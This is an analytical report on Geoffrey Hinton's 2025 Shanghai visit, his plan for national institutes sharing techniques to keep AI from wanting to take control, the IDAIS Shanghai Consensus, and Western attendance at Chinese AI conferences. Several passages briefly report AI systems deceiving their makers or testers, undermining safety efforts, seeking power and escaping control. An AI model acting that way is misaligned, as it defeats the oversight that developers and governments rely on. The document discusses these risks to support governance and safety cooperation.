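Hinton's proposal assumes that governments cooperate when their interests coincide. He expects no cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, where their interests clash. But no government wants to lose power to a machine. He told Yicai that a country that found a way to prevent an AI takeover would gladly tell the others. It would do so out of self-interest, since another country's runaway system could harm it too.

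Countries would nonetheless keep competing to build the smartest AI, and Hinton does not ask them to stop. Under the plan he described in Shanghai, and in more detail to Zhao, each country would have its own research institute with access to that country's best model. The institute would test techniques for making the model not want to take control, and tell institutes abroad which ones worked without revealing how the model was made. CnAISDA was already a plausible candidate for China's institute.

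This plan needs much less trust than the verification Altman called for in 2023. An institute in Beijing could test a technique it received from London on a Chinese model, without taking anyone's word for the result or inspecting a British data centre.

The plan does not ensure that anyone uses the techniques they receive. If a technique made a model slower or less capable, a government in a race might leave it out, and its rivals would have no way to know. That is a reason to want inspections as well.

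### Can benevolence be separated from capability?

The proposal works only if a country can share its methods for making AI benevolent without revealing its methods for making AI smart. Hinton told Zhao that the two problems were "more or less independent", but he had been more tentative in his conversation with Zhou. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that he suggested separate training techniques for intelligence and for kindness. He cautioned that a technique that makes today's models kind might fail on much smarter ones, just as Newton's laws work at low speeds but fail near the speed of light. He said it might not be possible to separate the two, but that the possibility deserved serious research.

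Some safety work is easy to separate from work on making models stronger. One of Hinton's suggestions is to select training data more carefully. Developers now train their models on almost everything they can find, which may include the diaries of serial killers, and he would not teach a child to read from those. Hinton thinks more careful selection would help but would not solve the problem. A list of what to leave out, or a good test of whether a model is lying, would help any developer and reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

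Training methods are a harder case. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method also turned raw language models into assistants that people would pay for. A country that had shared it for safety reasons would also have given its rivals a large part of what made ChatGPT work.

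The two may also be linked more deeply, because looking after someone well takes intelligence. A system has to understand what people need and foresee how its actions will affect them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi argued, in a discussion that Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* summarises, that safety might require making systems smarter and more discriminating instead of more constrained. Zhou's similar "45-degree law" holds that safety and capability should rise together, like a diagonal line on a graph. At WAIC he proposed a scale on which each more capable class of AI would have to meet its own safety standard.

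If Choi and Zhou are right, nobody will ever have a finished safety method to share. Each advance in capability will need new safety work, and researchers will have to do that work on the most powerful models, which governments and companies guard most closely. The most important knowledge would then be the hardest to share. This seems to me a bigger problem than the usual reluctance of rivals to share their work.

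Hinton's design partly answers this. His institutes would have access to their own countries' best models, so they could repeat the tests at each new level and share only the technique with other countries. He also doesn't need the separation to be perfect. He told Zhao that any collaboration was much better than none, citing the United States and Russia, which worked together on the space station despite very bad relations. This is a good defence of a modest exchange of tests, failures and advice about data, but it gives less support to the larger hope that a country would share the method it used to control its strongest system.

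Hinton also complains that people talk about aligning AI with human values as if humans agreed on what "good" means. He compares such alignment to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. A technique that reliably gave an AI a lasting concern for people could probably also give it a lasting loyalty to a ruling party. Hinton avoids some of this problem by asking governments to agree on one narrow aim, an AI that does not want to take over, but he can't control what else they would do with the technique.

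### What the Shanghai Consensus asks

The IDAIS scientists addressed a gap in Hinton's plan, since they wanted commitments that others could check. They asked for three things in the Shanghai Consensus:

- Developers should have to give assurances of safety before releasing advanced models, through rigorous evaluations and attempts to make the models misbehave, and should keep monitoring them afterwards.
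- Governments should agree on verifiable red lines for what AI systems must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections to finished ones.

Most of this was familiar from the group's earlier statements.

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
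| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements, safety assurance and money for research on verification |
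| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines and safe-by-design research |

The Venice group had written in more detail about enforcement. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the version published in Noema, proposed that developers be required to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and that countries could deny market access to those that ignored the global standards. The Shanghai group mainly added evidence. Earlier statements had mostly treated the danger as a future one, but the 2025 signatories wrote that some existing systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts, and they gave examples.

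IDAIS lists 32 signatories. Besides Hinton, Yao and Bengio, they include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that helps set China's AI standards. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, as did Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's xAI.

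Chinese industry was less well represented than in Beijing the year before, when the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance both signed. Neither company appears on the Shanghai list, and BAAI, whose leaders had signed in Beijing and Venice, is also absent. The United States had put BAAI on its Entity List four months earlier, though nothing published connects the listing to BAAI's absence. The 2025 statement therefore had stronger links to the Chinese government's testers than the Beijing one, but weaker links to the companies that would have to carry out its requests.

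The statement's Chinese title commits the signatories to ensuring "human control" of advanced AI, but Hinton does not expect such control to last. Signing it would still be consistent with his view if he thought people needed to keep control for as long as possible while they learned to make AI benevolent.

### How people received the visit

The officials were welcoming but spoke in general terms. Chen spoke of a global framework to steer AI towards a beneficial, safe and fair future, and Long spoke of development and safety together. Neither readout includes a commitment to a new institute or an exchange of methods. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both men, since he had spoken about it so much in public.

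Hinton was a celebrity to the wider audience. Pandaily reported a standing ovation when he joined a panel, and Chinese journalists emphasized that he stood through his keynote. His tiger analogy for the danger of AI spread quickly on social media, helped by a well-known Chinese phrase, *yang hu wei huan*, meaning to raise a tiger and invite disaster.

His conversation with Zhou attracted attention for a different claim, that chatbots able to handle images as well as text are already conscious. Hinton thinks people use words like "experience" correctly while holding a mistaken theory of what they mean. He illustrated this with rods tossed in the air. A randomly oriented rod is about 115 times as likely to be within one degree of horizontal as within one degree of vertical, because there is only one vertical direction and a whole circle of horizontal ones. Most people assume the rods are as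 likely to end up nearly vertical as nearly horizontal. This is a good example of a wrong intuition, but it doesn't by itself show that his own theory of consciousness is right.

China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that Chinese and foreign experts at WAIC had reached a consensus on working together to govern AI. The speakers disagreed, however, about how dangerous AI is. Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner who spoke at the same science plenary as Hinton, returned to Shanghai less than seven weeks later for another conference. He told its opening session that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The city's website carried Sutton's dismissal of such warnings in September, after treating Hinton's warning as wisdom in July.

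Foreign coverage of WAIC's opening day treated Hinton's visit as a lesser story. *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), published in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that relies on the international news agencies, led with Li Qiang and contrasted his speech with the low-regulation strategy that Donald Trump had published days before. The cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber did cover Hinton and the Consensus, and reported his criticism of American executives, including Musk and Altman, as driven by profit.

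The American business press paid more attention two and a half weeks later, when Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI should have "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), a full Fortune article about the Las Vegas remarks, does not mention Shanghai and traces the tiger cub analogy to an April interview with CBS News. The omission is understandable because, apart from the plan for national institutes, Hinton had said little in Shanghai that he had not already told Western audiences.

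### What Hinton has said since

The maternal instincts were a more specific version of what Hinton had called benevolence in Shanghai. He knows of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and it works because evolution made the mother care. He wants developers to make AI care about people in a similar way. He argues that an AI that truly cared about people would not rewrite its own code to stop caring, just as most mothers would not switch off their instincts if they could. In December, GZERO Media (2025) linked this idea to his earlier proposal, noting that a Chinese or American team that found out how to instil such instincts would have something worth sharing with the other side.

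Hinton told Zhao that he did not expect the United States to join such collaboration while Trump was in power. He suggested that European countries, Singapore and South Korea could start without it, and that China "could maybe be a very important partner". He thought China's leaders were more likely to understand the danger because many of them were engineers. This is weak evidence, because an engineering degree from the 1980s has little to do with neural networks. In the same interview, he warned that AI makes it very easy for a government to suppress dissent, and he named both the United States and China. TMTPost published the remark in English.

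Hinton discussed China and the United States again in a BBC interview in January 2026. According to *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026), published by Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, he compared cooperation against an AI takeover to US-Soviet efforts to prevent nuclear war. He also thought China's leaders might handle mass unemployment better, because they regarded the unemployed as their responsibility, while American companies left them to the government.

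In January Hinton expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, in about ten years. By October he was talking about a couple of years to adapt, and his requests had become more concrete. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that he had attended a closed briefing for American senators and now favoured approving AI like new drugs, with developers proving to independent assessors that a model was safe before releasing it.

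A few days later, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for a global organisation that would write rules for confining AI models with hacking skills and keep a record of failures. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton answered that he was describing a risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Drug-style approval and containment don't require knowing how to make an AI benevolent, which may be why he turned to them as the time got shorter.

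In November the American programme Firing Line interviewed Hinton about his forthcoming book. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) translated the interview under the headline *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), or "China understands AI far more deeply than the US government", which came from a comparison between the two governments in the interview. The translation also includes his opinion that people will not be able to stay in charge of AI.

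## Which Western speakers came and which stayed away, 2018 to 2026

Hinton did not return to WAIC in July 2026, and Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt were also absent. Thome sees these absences as part of a longer decline in American representation at the conference, alongside a decline in cooperation on AI. The decline in representation is clear among company executives but much harder to see among academics, since professors from Berkeley, Harvard and Montreal were on the 2026 programme.

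The table lists some of the Western appearances. It leaves out BAAI's 2024 conference and most of the 2023 speakers. "Not stated" means that published accounts don't specify whether the speaker travelled.

| Conference | Speaker | Position then | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC 2019 | Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | In person | Debate with Jack Ma |
| WAIC 2020 | Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Video | Self-driving cars |
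| BAAI 2023 | Sam Altman | OpenAI | Video | Cooperation on AGI safety |
| BAAI 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus) | Video | Machines smarter than people |
| WAIC 2023 | Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Video | Robots, self-driving cars, regulation |
| WAIC 2024 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Not stated | International report on AI safety |
| WAIC 2024 | Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | Not stated | Weaknesses of alignment methods |
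| WAIC 2024 | Chris Meserole | Frontier Model Forum | Not stated | Safety testing |
| BAAI 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton | Université de Montréal; University of Alberta | Not stated | Keynotes |
| WAIC 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus) | In person | Digital and biological intelligence |
| WAIC 2025 | Eric Schmidt | Relativity Space; formerly Google | In person | US–China cooperation |
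| WAIC 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; LawZero | Not stated | Keynote that covered safety |
| WAIC 2025 | Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield | University of California, Berkeley; Johns Hopkins University | Not stated | Panel that covered safety |
| BAAI 2026 | Whitfield Diffie | Cryptographer | In person | Opening keynote |
| BAAI 2026 | Andrew Barto | University of Massachusetts Amherst (emeritus) | Not stated | Opening keynote |
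| WAIC 2026 | Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | Not stated | Keynote |
| WAIC 2026 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; LawZero | Not stated | The UN's work on AI governance |
| WAIC 2026 | Alondra Nelson | Institute for Advanced Study | Not stated | Forum on frontier AI and agents |
| WAIC 2026 | Lawrence Lessig | Harvard Law School | Not stated | Cooperation instead of rivalry |

### Musk, Ma and the corporate sponsors

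WAIC's best-known early session was a debate in August 2019 between Musk and Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Musk said people underestimate AI because they imagine something like a clever human, when it will become far more capable than that. Ma replied that people would stay ahead, since people had invented computers and he had never seen a computer invent a person. This is a weak argument, because programmers had long been able to write chess programs that could beat them.

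They also disagreed about work. Ma thought machines would free people to enjoy life, with a working week of about 12 hours. Musk thought AI would make most jobs pointless, and that the last one left would be writing AI software, until AI took over that too. Thome mentions that they agreed about population, as both worried that the world would end up with too few people. In 2019 Musk, the foreign guest, gave the warning, while Ma, the Chinese host, was reassuring. By 2025 Chinese speakers such as Zheng Nanning were giving their own warnings on WAIC's main stage.

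Musk addressed WAIC by video in 2020 and said Tesla would have the basic functions of a fully self-driving car ready that year. In July 2023, again by video, he said full self-driving might arrive later that year. He also predicted that robots would outnumber people and said governments should oversee the development of superintelligence. Thome describes him as a high-level participant until 2025.

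Thome also lists Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, among the speakers of those years. Kissinger died in November 2023, so he cannot have spoken at WAIC after that summer. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, attended WAIC in 2026. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection with Triolo and colleagues, that Chinese contacts often told him AI diplomacy lacked a figure like Kissinger, with standing on both sides.

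American companies had begun to withdraw as sponsors of the Shanghai conference by 2023. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were all "strategic partners", the top tier of sponsors, in 2019. In 2023 the only American sponsor was the chipmaker Qualcomm, one tier down, according to Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*. Qu reported in *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week* that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla would still attend that year, but OpenAI would not. Altman had spoken to the Beijing conference less than four weeks earlier, so OpenAI was not refusing every Chinese invitation that summer.

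### Safety specialists in 2024

Many of the Western speakers at WAIC 2024 worked on AI safety or policy. On 5 July Concordia AI held a forum there with Bengio, several American academics and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Bengio presented the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, which found that existing technical methods for reducing the risks were inadequate. He wanted countries to agree on risk thresholds and build early warning systems, and he wanted more money for AI that is safe by design. Song explained how easily attackers can defeat the protections in current models and described newer techniques that change a model's behaviour by acting on its internal workings.

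The frontier labs had an indirect presence at this forum through Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. He advised testers to allow for the fact that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, to test the whole system that people will use as well as the model inside it, and to ask how much more harm someone could do with the model than with an ordinary web search. Meserole and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory both called for international cooperation on testing. Meserole also wanted a "shared vocabulary" so that experts in different countries would mean the same thing by terms such as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

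The Western guests had different ideas about how governments should proceed. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, presented a plan for a framework convention, under which states would first agree on principles and then negotiate detailed protocols. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie doubted that national leaders could agree on AI safety soon. He preferred "safety in parallel", in which American and Chinese specialists would compare good practice first and leaders might make an agreement later. Sheehan's approach requires much less from politicians, but it leaves each country free to ignore the specialists' recommendations.

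### Schmidt and Shum in 2025

The 2025 guest list combined safety researchers with former technology executives such as Craig Mundie and Schmidt, who now ran the rocket company Relativity Space. China Daily's *Who they are* (2025), a set of short biographies of leading guests, included serving executives from only two big Western companies, the industrial equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens. The announced Western headliners spoke, and Concordia AI, whose staff attended the opening, reported main-forum appearances by Hinton, Bengio, Schmidt, Russell and Mundie.

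On the main stage, Schmidt and Harry Shum discussed how the United States and China could cooperate. Schmidt proposed red lines, personnel exchanges and work on non-proliferation, which in AI means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other third parties. Shum wanted the two countries to cooperate on basic research and set up regular channels for talks on specific topics, which he thought would build trust.

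The proposals differ greatly in difficulty. Universities could arrange exchanges or joint basic research if the two governments let them. Red lines that bind both countries would require the governments to negotiate. Non-proliferation may be the hardest to reconcile with Chinese practice, because the leading Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of many of their models. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can take them back. A serious non-proliferation agreement would therefore have to limit releases by both these companies and the American companies that publish models.

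Xinhua instead quoted Schmidt as saying that in 2023 he had felt China had not yet fully recognised AI's potential and power, but that its models had since made "tremendous progress". Thome repeats this remark and doesn't mention the proposals.

### The speakers of 2026

Before the 2026 conference, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) announced four prizewinners: Sutton, Bengio, the quantum cryptographer Gilles Brassard and the chemist Omar Yaghi. In *WAIC Highlights Part Two*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) reported on the opening day that Sutton had given his keynote, Bengio had introduced the UN's framework for AI governance, and Brassard and Yaghi had discussed the use of AI in science. Yaghi, who is at Berkeley, is the only one of the four who works in the United States; the others work at Canadian universities.

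Less than two weeks before Bengio's talk, the UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It convened all 193 member states and drew on the first report of a new international scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Graylin notes that most of the non-governmental groups that made submissions to the UN process ranked safety first, while governments prioritised building their own capacity to use AI. Bengio was therefore presenting the UN's approach at the same conference where China was launching its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries had agreed to found.

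Bengio also spoke at Concordia AI's forum with Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office for part of 2022. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists the forum's subjects as open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Zheng had warned on the main stage in 2025 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

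Lessig, a Harvard law professor, spoke at a forum that UNESCO hosted with the China University of Political Science and Law. *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI* (Lessig, 2026) argues that no nation yet has all the answers and that scientists and governments must work together "rather than retreat behind geopolitical rivalry". His appeal was more general than Schmidt's the year before.

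Sutton and Bengio disagree about how dangerous AI is, and both spoke in the 2026 main forum. Sutton had dismissed fear of AI as exaggerated ten months earlier, also in Shanghai. BAAI had also put both men on its 2025 programme. These invitations are poor evidence that Chinese organisers favour one side of the disagreement.

Other Western visitors came to listen or to take part in smaller sessions. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who had spoken at the 2023 Beijing conference, sat in the audience for Xi's speech. It also says that people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, a group it describes as dominant in Silicon Valley, were "notably few" in Shanghai. Paul Triolo, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, joined a panel on international cooperation, where he described a proposal from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis for an American self-regulatory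 body for AI companies.

### Did any frontier lab take part?

Press reports in 2025 described xAI, Musk's AI company, as the only major American lab that sent staff to WAIC. The claim applies only to labs, not to American technology companies in general. Particle's *U.S. and China Clash Over AI Governance at Shanghai Conference* lists Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon among more than 800 companies showing products that year. Particle is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence, but both accounts could be true because Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also sells many products that have little to do with frontier research.

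The labs' employees could also take part in the week's discussions without appearing at WAIC. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Shanghai Consensus, the statement from the IDAIS meeting held just before the conference opened. His signature shows that an employee of an absent lab could openly sign a document alongside Chinese scientists and a former Chinese vice foreign minister. It doesn't establish that he was in Shanghai, and he may have signed for himself rather than for Anthropic.

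OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI probably sent no prominent speakers in 2026, but it is unclear whether they sent anyone at all. The Shanghai government's announcement and closing report name nobody from these labs, and neither does Yicai's account of the leading speakers. Triolo, who wrote at length about the safety sessions, describes Chinese labs, institutes and standards bodies working together, and mentions American labs only as the subject of discussion. A senior executive from one of the four labs would almost certainly have attracted attention, but a researcher on a panel at one of nearly 160 forums, or an employee visiting the trade fair, might not have.

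### Why the labs stayed away

Most of the explanations come from analysts and journalists. The one with the most direct support is politics at home. Aitken's 2023 Fox News article on that year's WAIC, *American companies keep distance from China AI conference amid accessibility concerns*, quoted Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. Singleton said American executives knew that working with Chinese technology giants "could quickly get them into hot water with U.S. policymakers".

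The political risk grew after Trump returned to office. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance criticised those who partnered with China. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI safety with Tegmark and researchers from Beijing. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to "tell the United States how to regulate AI". If a senator could be attacked for hosting Chinese scientists, a company that depends on Washington for export rules and government contracts could expect trouble for sending its chief executive to a conference that Xi was opening. But Bessent's attack cannot explain decisions made before 2026, and none of this shows what any lab's managers discussed.

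The fall in sponsorship fits the political explanation well. Microsoft and Amazon still had Chinese business in 2023 and still planned to attend, but they no longer paid to be listed as top sponsors. If they had lost interest in China, they would have had little reason to come.

The labs may also have skipped the Shanghai fair because they had no commercial reason to go. OpenAI, for one, did not offer its products in China, while most of the Western companies that kept coming, including Tesla, Qualcomm, Siemens and Schneider Electric, had something to sell there. This explains less well why a lab would refuse to talk to Chinese scientists, since Altman addressed BAAI in 2023 without a Chinese business, and OpenAI and Anthropic staff joined the same programme.

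The labs' own policies towards China also hardened. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report on the contest for AI leadership on 14 May 2026, in which it argued that advanced chips remained essential. It also warned that Chinese labs could come within a few months of the United States by using gaps in export controls, computers abroad and copying from American models. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported during the conference that Anthropic was among the American companies that had accused Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DigiChina's *Forum* noted that American labs kept emphasising the risks of China's rise in AI.

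A company that says such things would be an awkward guest at an event celebrating Chinese AI, but these documents concern chips and copying, and the accounts of them don't mention conferences. Bowman's signature suggests that Anthropic, at least in 2025, did not think its views on export controls ruled out contact between its researchers and Chinese experts on safety. Heads of frontier AI companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian in France a few weeks before WAIC 2026, so a general reluctance to attend political summits doesn't explain the absences.

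Legal caution is the explanation with the least evidence. US export rules generally exempt information presented at a conference open to the public, so a prepared lecture is fairly safe even at BAAI, which is on the Entity List. A private conversation about unpublished training methods could violate the rules, so a company's lawyers might prefer that nobody went. But this concern applies most clearly to BAAI, and the United States has not listed WAIC itself. It also did not deter the academics, since Bengio, Sutton, Diffie and Barto all accepted places on BAAI's programme after the listing.

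Politics and the lack of business probably reinforced each other in keeping frontier labs away. The labs had little to sell in Shanghai, and a prominent visit could damage their standing in Washington. Retired executives faced less of this pressure because they had no company to protect, and professors because their employers had interests beyond AI. xAI appears to be the exception among the labs, and its owner had a large car factory in Shanghai.

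### What the guest counts can show

The organisers' figures for 2026 vary between reports. On the opening day, Li and colleagues reported more than 1,400 guests and nine laureates. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), published the day after the close, gives 1,568 experts and 11 laureates. The totals come from different stages of the event, and the number of forums also rose between the two reports, from more than 140 to nearly 160. The laureate counts use different definitions: the nine had won the Turing Award or a Nobel Prize, while the 11 also include winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

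The conference had 12 laureates of the same three prizes in 2025 and 11 in 2026, while the total number of guests went from 1,572 to 1,568. China Daily called the 2025 line-up the most esteemed in the conference's history. Hinton's absence in 2026 therefore made little difference to either count. It is also weak evidence about American policy, since he is based in Canada and finds travel painful.

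According to the closing report, 432 of the 1,568 experts, or about 28 per cent, were foreign guest speakers, so WAIC remained an international event. But "foreign" covers a minister from Kazakhstan and a German manager who lives in Shanghai as well as a professor from Harvard, and the report does not break the figure down by country or employer. The laureates were not all foreign, since the 2025 guest list included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua.

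Country counts are just as hard to compare. China Daily's 2025 figure of 73 countries and regions describes where the guests came from. The 2026 figure of 102 counts countries and international organisations that sent official representatives, about 80 of which attended the high-level meeting on governance. Because the two figures measure different things, the rise from 73 to 102 doesn't show diplomatic progress. Some estimates put 2026 registrations for the trade fair above 200,000, enough to crash the ticketing system, but most of those people came to see the robots and chips.

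## The case that speaking in China makes AI safer

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, has a fairly detailed account of how meetings between Chinese and Western scientists could make AI safer. He has worked with both Western and Chinese organizations, advising OpenAI around 2019 on releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and helping BAAI develop its AI principles. He has a professional stake in the argument because Concordia AI holds forums at WAIC. Most people who share his view defend contact between experts in general, and treat conference speeches as one part of it.

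### Why both countries might want to talk

The argument starts from a danger that China and the US share. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse, pointed out that Chinese and American developers use much the same designs and training methods. If one country's models learn to deceive their testers, the other's may well do so too. Yoshua Bengio concludes that "the US has to sit down with China". In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*, he added that China wants talks even more, because the leading models are American. In Shanghai, Hinton made a similar argument about shared interests.

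Max Tegmark thinks that whoever builds AGI first will lose control of it. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* reports his view that China's government likes its power and has no reason to let a company build something that would take it away. According to Newsio, Tegmark also recalled Musk describing a high-level meeting in early 2023 where Musk raised AGI with Chinese officials. The story is second-hand, but it is an example of a foreigner raising the subject in private rather than on stage.

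Stuart Russell compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, according to Faggella in the podcast episode *Stuart Russell*, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If Tegmark is right, a government that understands the danger will hold back for its own sake, so a speech that convinces it of the danger is enough. In Russell's view, however, a government could understand the danger and still race, because holding back alone would let its rival win. He therefore wants red lines that governments enforce, and suggests starting with principles that countries already agree on.

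Contact could also correct Western beliefs about China. An American who has met Chinese safety researchers in Shanghai will find it harder to believe that nobody in China cares about AI safety. In a Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse argues against the idea that America need not bother with safety because China doesn't. Concordia AI has counted about 31 groups in China that have published several papers on AI safety. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that Chinese and American experts still talk seriously about AI's risks, though the rivalry gets more attention.

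### From a speech to an agreement

A Chinese scientist who warns about loss of control may seem to be obstructing a national priority. If a Nobel laureate gives the same warning at a conference that the premier has opened, the scientist can cite the laureate. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the founding of CnAISDA as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Visitors like Altman and Hinton could strengthen the position of these experts, but they did not introduce the idea. Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that surpass humans eight years before Altman addressed his conference.

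The next step is for experts to meet often enough to develop common terms and some trust. Russell credits the IDAIS meetings, which he helped to start, with producing a list of red lines. He explained to Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what "safe" means. People can more easily list things a system must never do, so red lines are a convenient subject for countries that disagree about much else.

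Trust between governments may not be necessary at first. Graylin and colleagues recount that participants in a session at WAIC 2026 cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In it, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals for ships operating close to each other, even though the two countries remained adversaries. An AI version might include common categories for incidents, a standard way to report them and agreed thresholds for deciding which are urgent.

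When governments decide to negotiate, these terms and contacts should already exist. Tse wants the two countries to agree on red lines, share the results of tests that give early warning, and plan what to do if a model crosses a threshold. He prefers this to the approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under that approach, countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's systems. Tse objects that nobody can say exactly which advance should trigger an attack, and that attacking a rival's data centres could start a war.

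The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, showed why preparation might help. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift export controls. At WAIC that July, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Xue Lan of Tsinghua acknowledged that the governments might have expected different things from the talks. Concordia AI reports that both saw value in unofficial discussions between experts.

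The Geneva talks, however, count somewhat against this case. Altman had addressed the BAAI conference by video almost a year earlier, IDAIS had met twice, and staff of American labs had held private talks with Chinese experts. None of this prevented the misunderstanding. Supporters can answer that a year is a short time and that China did not send its scientists, but the second answer implies that the scientists had little say over who went.

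### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have studied how groups of experts bring their shared view of a problem into policymaking. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, calls such a group an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. They may belong to different professions, and conferences are one way their ideas spread abroad.

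Haas thinks such experts matter most when leaders face a technical problem and are unsure where their own interests lie, often after a shock. The experts explain the problem's causes and the likely results of each option, which helps leaders decide what they want. If experts gain positions in ministries or international bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis. Leaders sometimes consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made, but Haas argues that experts brought in for political reasons can still change the policy. On this theory, an official who invites Hinton for prestige might still come away with a different view of AI's dangers.

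The scientists who sign IDAIS statements fit most of Haas's definition. They want to prevent the same catastrophe, broadly agree on how it could happen, and ask for red lines. They fit the definition less well on standards of evidence. Specialists at Concordia AI's 2024 forum in Shanghai agreed that existing methods for evaluating safety were insufficient and ad hoc. Paul Triolo thinks common tests and benchmarks are a practical subject for cooperation, because evaluating increasingly autonomous models raises similar problems in every country. Work on such tests would help to develop shared standards of evidence.

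The wider field is also divided, since Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton reject much of what Hinton and Bengio believe about the dangers of AI. Haas warns that when experts split into factions, governments tend to settle the issue on political grounds. He also reports that earlier studies of American policy found that scientists had slight and temporary influence at best.

### What the Pugwash scientists did

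As a precedent, supporters most often cite the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Scientists at the March 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing drew a parallel with Cold War cooperation in their statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. About 30 scientists attended the first Pugwash conference, held in the Canadian village of that name in 1957, two years after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists to warn the world about nuclear war. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

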